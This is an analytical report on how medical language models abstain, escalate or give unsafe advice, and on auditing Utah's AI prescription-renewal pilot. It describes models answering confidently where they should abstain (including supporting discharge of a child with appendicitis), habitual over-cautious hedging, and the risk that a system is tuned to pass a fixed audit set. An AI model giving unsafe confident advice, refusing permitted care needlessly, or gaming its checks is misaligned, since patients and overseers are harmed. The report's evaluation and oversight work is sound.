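Several benchmarks test whether models abstain when they should. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) removed the right answer from medical exam questions and added the option "I abstain". Leading models rarely chose it, even when the researchers showed them only the possible answers, without the question.

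Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, deleted key facts from exam questions and added an option to abstain. Human reviewers thought abstaining was right for 77.6% of a sample of the altered questions. A model abstained on only 13.2% of the questions where it should have, and 71.4% of its abstentions were justified. The researchers conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily, but abstaining at random would have been justified about 77.6% of the time, so there is no sign that it picked the right questions. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 49 questions and seven abstentions, which would make them very imprecise.

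*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from 2026. It used MedQA questions with no right answer, conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench, and queries that physicians wrote to provoke unsafe advice. The table shows how often each model gave an answer or specific advice when it should have abstained, asked for more information or escalated. The second figure in each cell is the rate with a safety prompt that told the model to abstain, ask or escalate when appropriate.

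| Model | MedQA, no right answer | HealthBench | Provocative queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

One of the provocative queries described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asked for notes to discharge the child with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 supported the discharge, with or without the safety prompt, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro refused.

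The exam results probably exaggerate the danger to patients. A model that picks the least bad of several wrong options may do so because exams usually require an answer, and patients' questions don't usually come with a list of options. The HealthBench conversations are closer to real use, although AI models graded the replies.

### HealthBench: uncertainty and emergencies

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores replies to realistic health conversations against checklists written by physicians. According to TechRound, the checklists contain 48,562 criteria, and an AI grader awards or deducts points for each. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that one theme tests whether a model expresses uncertainty when the situation or the evidence is unclear. Another tests whether it sends people to emergency care when they need it and not otherwise.

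*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) reports 482 conversations in the emergency theme. The majority view among physicians was that 139 were emergencies, 134 were not, and 180 depended on facts the user had not given. In these 180, a good reply asks for the missing facts or explains which ones would make the situation an emergency. The other 29 had no majority view.

Handler and colleagues found that when important facts were missing, the five models answered inappropriately in 5% to 36% of conversations that looked urgent and in 73% to 96% of those where nothing looked dangerous. The models therefore seem to respond more to alarming words than to missing information.

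The second range may be too harsh, though. In one of these conversations, a patient described recurrent hand tremors. Grok 3 listed possible causes and recommended follow-up care, yet met few of the physicians' criteria. Many patients would find such a list useful.

Scores for newer models are harder to interpret because they combine all the themes. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, did substantially better on a set of health tests than GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March. LLM Reference lists a July score of 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional, a harder version of HealthBench. A model could raise these combined scores by explaining more fully, without getting better at abstaining.

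### Over-refusal and hedging by habit

Teaching a model to abstain can make it refuse questions it could answer well. Handler and colleagues checked for this by including exam questions that had a right answer. With the safety prompt, Grok 3 improved most on the unanswerable questions but became less accurate on the answerable ones, where the other four models lost only about one percentage point. In HealthBench conversations with enough information for a direct answer, the models asked for more information or escalated 3.5% of the time on average, with or without the prompt. Over-refusal is a risk, but it was not the main problem in these tests.

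A model can also learn to hedge with the same cautious phrase whatever the evidence. In the tremor conversation, the safety prompt led Grok 3 to put an examination first and say when emergency care would be needed. Its score rose from 0.08 to 0.75, although the patient had provided no new facts. The new reply was probably safer, but the same prompt might also produce caution for a patient who doesn't need it.

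Machcha and colleagues found that adding an option to abstain raised the models' measured uncertainty much more than deleting key facts did. The models may respond more to a question's format than to its content. The result could also be an artefact of the measure, which counts how many options remain plausible, because an extra option can raise that count by itself.

Asking a model to reason before it answers might help it abstain, but studies disagree. Machcha and colleagues found almost no effect, whereas in *CLEAR* (2026), a test of 17 models, reasoning helped most of them abstain when no option was right. *CLEAR* also varied the wording of the option to abstain, using "None of the above", "I don't know" and "I need assistance". If a model's decision to abstain depends on the evidence, the wording should make little difference.

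Whether physicians abstain appears to depend on how difficult the case is. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians and language models graded answers to clinical questions and could abstain. Physicians abstained more often as the questions got harder. The two models whose grades were closest to the physicians' never abstained.

Developers could test a model's hedging with pairs of conversations that differ in one decisive fact. For example, one version might omit how long a patient's chest pain has lasted and the other include it. A useful hedge would include a question about the duration in the first version and disappear or change in the second.

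### Does trained abstention carry over to new patients?

As with learned deferral for images, a model trained with an abstention reward learns when to abstain only from the patients in its training data. Suppose a model trained on adults learns to answer whenever a certain pattern appears, because it is then right 95% of the time. With t = 0.9, the average reward for these answers is 0.5. If the same pattern leads to the right answer for only 60% of infants, the average reward for answering would be −3. But a model trained without infants never receives that penalty, so it would answer for infants as readily as for adults.

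The best evidence of carry-over to new patients is from Uganda. MANANA was trained only on cohort A, and cohort B came from different clinicians with different prescribing habits. Among seizures whose type was recorded, 37% in cohort A and 73% in cohort B were focal, meaning they started in one part of the brain. A confidence threshold of 0.90 worked about as well in cohort B, where 96% of the accepted first choices matched the physician's, compared with 94% in cohort A. XGBoost, a standard statistical method trained on the same patients, did much worse in cohort B. At first visits where the physician prescribed one drug, its success rate fell from 70% to 42%, while MANANA's fell from 90% to 87%.

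This is encouraging, but both cohorts were mostly children at specialist centres in one country. The system's intended users include general clinicians in places without specialists, where notes may be shorter and patients may be different.

Testoni and Calixto (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that the reliability of language models' uncertainty estimates depends on the medical specialty and the type of question, so a confidence threshold chosen for heart disease may not suit skin disease. Maximin Lange, who has tested models with colleagues at King's College London and MIT, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that recommendations for patients in unfamiliar contexts came with the same confidence score as those for textbook cases.

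Good calibration on familiar cases also doesn't show that a model will be well calibrated on unfamiliar ones. In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) trained a medical image model to give a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Its calibration error for chest X-ray findings was about 1 percentage point, compared with 30 for a version that wrote its answers. But the test images came from the same sources as the training images, and they did not measure performance on unfamiliar data. Strong and colleagues also tested their deferral system only on familiar kinds of report.

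A stronger test would exclude a whole group from training, such as infants or one hospital's patients, and then compare error rates among the answers the model still gives.

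## Utah's AI prescription renewals and how their escalations are audited

In January 2026 Utah began the first state-approved programme in the United States in which an AI system legally takes part in deciding whether to renew a prescription, according to Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot and a telehealth service. Although a clinician has already chosen the drug, the system can be confident and wrong about renewing it if it is not told that the patient has since become pregnant, developed kidney disease or started bleeding.

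Utah law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend such rules for one company for a limited time. Its terms for Doctronic are in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, a 12-month agreement that both sides signed in October 2025.

### What the system may renew

About 190 drugs are eligible, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, lists the excluded classes as controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug or change a dose. A request works as follows:

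1. The patient proves their identity through an outside verification company and photographs the prescription label or pill bottle. The software checks that the names match and reads the drug and dose.
2. The system looks the patient up in Surescripts, a national database of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a Utah physician takes over.
3. The chatbot asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
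4. The system compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either approves the renewal or sends the case to a physician.

If the software can't match the name or read the label, it tells the patient it can't help and gives them an email address for technical support. It abstains without deferring to a clinician, and the patient may run out of medicine.

Utah's documents use "escalation" for every handover to a physician, including ordinary deferrals. Part 3B of the agreement provides three routes to a physician. Patients can ask for one at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The system must escalate when a case is too complex, it finds conflicting information, or the patient's condition suggests a complication of the drug. A case is too complex if it exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", but the agreement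 doesn't define these, so an outsider can't check whether the system followed them.

### Three phases of physician review

Part 3C of the agreement reduces the review in steps.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases every quarter |

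The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no pass mark. It could also cause confusion about the second phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in that phase, but the agreement requires a review of all of them.

The state has since changed the condition for leaving phase 1. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. This is a clear improvement, since a good record with allergy tablets is poor evidence about blood thinners. But the new rule replaces the agreement's count of patients with a count of prescriptions. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce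 Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately for a second or third prescription, so 250 prescriptions may represent far fewer than 250 people.

### Rules that ignore the model's confidence

The May memorandum proposed stricter rules for several drugs that had worried members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. The strictest rule was to exclude a drug entirely, which the office proposed for flecainide and similar heart-rhythm drugs. Flecainide treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones, especially in people with damaged hearts. The office has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used for headaches. The system now abstains for every patient on flecainide, including those whose prescriptions it could have renewed safely.

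For the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the office proposed a set of questions before each renewal. They cover:

- unusual bruising, blood in the stool or urine, coughing up blood, and small cuts that keep bleeding
- symptoms that suggest bleeding in the brain
- newly started drugs that interact with blood thinners, such as aspirin or ibuprofen
- recent or planned invasive procedures.

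A "yes" to any of these sends the case to a physician, even if the model is 99.9% confident that renewal is safe. This fixed rule prevents several reassuring answers from outweighing an alarming one, which can happen when a model combines all the evidence into one judgement and seems to have happened in some of ChatGPT Health's advice.

Fixed rules also send some patients to physicians unnecessarily. If patients who could safely continue the drug each have a 3% chance of reporting each of the list's roughly eight kinds of warning sign, independently, then about 22% of them (1 − 0.97⁸) will be sent to a physician. That rate seems acceptable for a drug that can cause fatal bleeding, but it would be excessive for a vitamin tablet.

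The questions work only if patients notice the signs and the chatbot interprets their answers correctly. Someone with a bleeding ulcer may mention an upset stomach but not think to describe black stools. The office therefore also proposed rules based on time, which can catch problems that have caused no symptoms. The first renewal of a blood thinner would last 30 days, and a physician would see the patient at about day 90 to check their kidney function and whether they still need the drug. Physician reviews would follow twice a year, and the system could not renew the drug without current laboratory results. Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would see a physician at day 60 and then every quarter.

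It is unclear how many of these proposals are in force. The office's published list of contract changes includes the removal of the two drugs but not the blood-thinner questions. The State of Utah's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, mention only a "clarification of process on certain drugs".

### What a missing health record hides

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but a full health record would also show laboratory results, blood pressure, new diagnoses, pregnancies and hospital visits. A prescription can still look active in the dispensing data after a specialist has told the patient to stop taking the drug. The patient's regular doctor might know this, but Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic doesn't tell that doctor about a renewal and leaves that to the patient, although it does send the renewal to Surescripts.

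Missing records can make a model confidently wrong. Suppose 1,000 people ask to renew metformin, a diabetes drug that can be dangerous when the kidneys fail. Fifteen of them have had a sharp fall in kidney function that appears in their hospital records. They don't know about it, so they give the same answers as the other 985, and the model reports 98.5% confidence that renewal is safe for each person. It is wrong about all of these patients, although it is perfectly calibrated across the group. No confidence threshold can separate the fifteen from the rest. The rule about conflicting information doesn't catch them either, because the model has no test result that conflicts with their answers.

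The office considered three responses in its memorandum. The first would have allowed a renewal only if Doctronic obtained the patient's record or the patient accepted a free video appointment. The second, which the office recommended, requires Doctronic to encourage patients to let it obtain their record or to accept the appointment, and to document the reason if they decline. The third would have changed nothing.

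The office argued that many human prescribers also lack full records. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from their own files. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and patients who can't get a renewal may stop treatment. The memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. But the office conceded that past records are most useful in long-term illness, and that a text conversation includes no physical examination to make up for missing records.

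Its main reason for not requiring records was that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which they matter most. The list only partly supports this, because it includes metformin and several statins, and the memorandum gives kidney tests for metformin and liver tests for statins as examples of what a record would add. Requiring records only for particular drugs would be a better compromise. The system could renew an allergy spray without records but send a metformin request to a physician if it found no recent kidney test. The proposed rule for blood thinners already works this way.

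### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system escalated the remaining 28%. Physicians considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious. The table converts the percentages into cases per 100 requests.

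| Per 100 requests | Physician would renew | Physician wanted more information or agreed with escalation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 | 72 |
| AI escalated | 8.7 | 19.3 | 28 |
| Total | 74.2 | 25.8 | 100 |

If the system should have escalated every case in which the physician wanted more information, it caught about three-quarters of the cases that needed a physician (19 of 26 per 100 cases). You can't see this from the 91% agreement rate, because most requests are routine. A system that renewed everything would have agreed with physicians in 74% of all cases, while Doctronic's agreed in 85%.

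The state also reported a more favourable figure, based on a second physician's review of the disputed renewals. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate. If only the remaining 3% should have been escalated, the system caught about 19 of 21.5 cases, or 90%. But the second review could only improve the result, since nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved. Even if two physicians each objected to a random 9% of renewals, at least one of them would approve more than 99%. The true catch rate could be below 75% if the first physicians approved renewals that they should have questioned.

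The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot missed a patient's kidney disease, the physician could miss it too and record an agreement. Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. The pilot was still in phase 1, which originally covered 250 patients, so the total was probably no more than a few hundred. With 250 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 63% to 84%.

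According to the state's slides, physicians also agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other, which is a fair reason not to count every disagreement as an AI error. But two physicians may disagree mostly about harmless details while the system misses something serious, so the severity of each disagreement also matters. An earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported that Doctronic had rated the risk in these disagreements as minor to moderate at most. The office also mentioned an outside adversarial-testing report that found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, and the office judged that existing safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

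### When a company can tune its own escalations

Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many escalations physicians found too cautious. The state says it is in no hurry for that change. Its rules require companies to treat an escalation as the tool working correctly, and the office says companies gain nothing by escalating less. That seems doubtful, because each escalation takes a physician's time. Oskowitz told the Associated Press (2026) that AI could let doctors manage thousands more patients than they do today.

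Tuning could still be worthwhile if it removed mostly unnecessary escalations. If twenty deferrals are as bad as one error, as in the first section, avoiding all 8.7 unnecessary escalations per 100 requests would offset at most 8.7 ÷ 20 = 0.43 additional missed cases. The system already misses about 6.5 by the first physician's standard, so a 7% increase in misses would cancel the benefit. Anyone who wants to approve such a change needs to know how many cases the system misses, and Doctronic can't learn that from the escalated cases alone.

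Retuning the system also makes the earlier results less relevant, since they describe a system that escalated more often. Michelle Mello, who studies health policy at Stanford, warned in a commentary cited by TechTarget that companies may significantly change an AI tool after it has been accepted, with less scrutiny than it received at the start. Utah could reduce this risk by returning the system to full physician review after any change to its escalation thresholds.

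### What 250 cases without harm can show

The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. Suppose the pilot reaches 250 cases without harming anyone. If the true rate of harm is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − p)²⁵⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result can't rule out with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 1.2%.

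A clean record in 250 cases is therefore compatible with harm to about 12 patients in every 1,000. The table shows how the limit changes with the number of cases.

| Cases with no harm | Highest rate still plausible | Harms this would mean in 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 25,900 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 100 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. The first row shows why the state was right to count each group of medicines separately. If blood thinners made up 4% of the first 250 prescriptions, there would be only 10 of them, and finding no harm among 10 patients would be almost no evidence of safety.

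The limits also assume that somebody notices and reports every harm. If patients and doctors report only half of the harms, 250 cases without a report are consistent with a true harm rate as high as about 2.4%. Repeated requests from the same patients weaken the evidence further. Most importantly, a physician approved every renewal in phase 1, so a clean record reflects the system and the physician together and can't show how often patients would be harmed once the physician stops checking.

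### How to audit the escalations

An audit should sample renewals as well as escalations, because missed cases, the requests that needed a physician but were renewed anyway, are found only among the renewals. In a hypothetical month, the system renews 7,200 prescriptions and escalates 2,800 requests. Auditors review 360 renewals and find 9 that needed a physician (2.5%). They also review 280 escalations and find that 196 were appropriate (70%) and the rest unnecessary. Applied to the whole month, these rates give an estimated 180 missed cases and 1,960 appropriate escalations, so the system caught about 92% of the 2,140 cases that needed a physician. Because the sample contained only 9 missed cases, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 85% to 96%.

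Random sampling finds rare errors slowly. If the system makes 1,000 renewals a month and 1% are dangerous, a 5% sample contains 50 renewals and has only a 39% chance of including a dangerous one. A 10% sample has a 63% chance. The agreement allows either share in phase 3. Auditors could do better by reviewing every blood thinner renewal and a smaller share of allergy tablet renewals, then weighting the results to reflect all patients.

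Auditors should also insert test cases that they know how the system should handle. An actor could request apixaban and mention black stools in everyday language, or request metformin while a test health record shows failing kidneys. Other cases could involve a recent pregnancy, an unusual combination of diseases or a patient who writes in Spanish. Real patients like these may be too rare to appear in a sample, and a reviewer who sees only the chat may not recognise them. If the system escalated 60 out of 60 such cases, auditors could be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than about 5% of similar ones. They would need new cases for each audit, since a company could adjust its system to pass a fixed set.

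The results should be broken down by drug, age, language, kidney disease and whether the patient has a regular doctor. Suppose the system catches 95% of the cases that need a physician among patients with full records, and 50% among those without. If patients without full records account for a tenth of these cases, the overall catch rate is still 90.5%. The agreement requires monthly reports to include agreement rates for approvals and refusals, but it doesn't require these breakdowns.

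The reviewers should be independent of Doctronic and should decide each case before seeing the system's decision. Otherwise, automation bias could lead a physician who first reads "renewal recommended" to agree. Two reviewers should assess some of the approved renewals as well as the disputed ones, so that second opinions can count against the system as well as for it. At least some reviewers also need the patient's full health record, or they will miss the same facts the chatbot missed.

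An audit of escalations should also record how long each patient waited for a physician and whether they ran out of medicine in the meantime. Utah doesn't yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefits patients, because it scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

### The medical board, the state and the FDA

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, including side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's medical situation has changed after six months. He gave the example of blood thinners, which become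 dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It said that a licensed physician was approving every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that it could cancel the pilot at any time. It also invited the board to examine the agreement and escalation rates. The state's answer is convincing for phase 1, but the board's objection applies mainly to the later phases, when a renewal can reach the pharmacy before any physician has seen it. However, the board's letter describes a more careful renewal process than many patients receive now. According to the May memorandum, covering clinicians often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review.

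The two sides have since formed a joint working group. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) also expressed concern about the pilot and urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Utah should have demanded evidence about renewals before the launch. Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 telehealth consultations in which the AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. Company scientists wrote that study, and diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from noticing that an old prescription is no longer safe.

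The federal position is unsettled. States regulate the practice of medicine, and the FDA regulates medical devices, including some software. Doctronic considers its system part of medical practice. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, published an argument that the system meets the definition of a device in FDA guidance. The advocacy group Public Citizen quotes a *New England Journal of Medicine* article that reaches a similar conclusion and warns that the FDA may choose not to act. An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot and wanted to encourage innovation while keeping safety central. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission. The makers of IDx-DR, by contrast, obtained FDA authorisation for their eye-screening software.

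### New pilots and outside evaluators

In October 2026 Utah added three pilots. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists them as first prescriptions for acne, prescription renewals, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that all three could eventually provide treatment without human review. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

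Nolla Health's acne pilot goes further than renewals because the AI diagnoses the patient and chooses the drug. The AI may therefore prescribe only certain creams and gels for mild acne, and must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. These exclusions are scope checks, though some depend on patients telling the truth.

The office has also set stricter conditions for such pilots than it originally set for Doctronic. At first, two independent Utah physicians must approve every prescription. To move to review after the fact, a company needs at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed "hard stops" (cases that the rules exclude) across hundreds of patients. Long-term monitoring must cover at least 10% of cases a month. The company must report any severe adverse event to the regulators within 24 hours and then return to full physician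 review.

These conditions still need the right test cases. If 97% of the people who use the acne service have simple acne that a cream can treat, a system that prescribes to everyone would agree with physicians 97% of the time and pass the first condition. It would fail the second only if the sample included excluded patients and somebody recognised them. A service that tells pregnant women not to apply may have no missed hard stops because it saw very few pregnant women during the review.

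Outside evaluators could close this gap. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Utah is introducing them alongside the new pilots. The state says that auditing firms and academic health organisations will review de-identified decision logs and test whether the systems' safeguards work. Logs alone would not show a pregnancy or kidney disease that a patient never mentioned. To find errors caused by such omissions, the evaluators would also need to insert test cases or get permission to compare a sample of decisions with patients' full health records.
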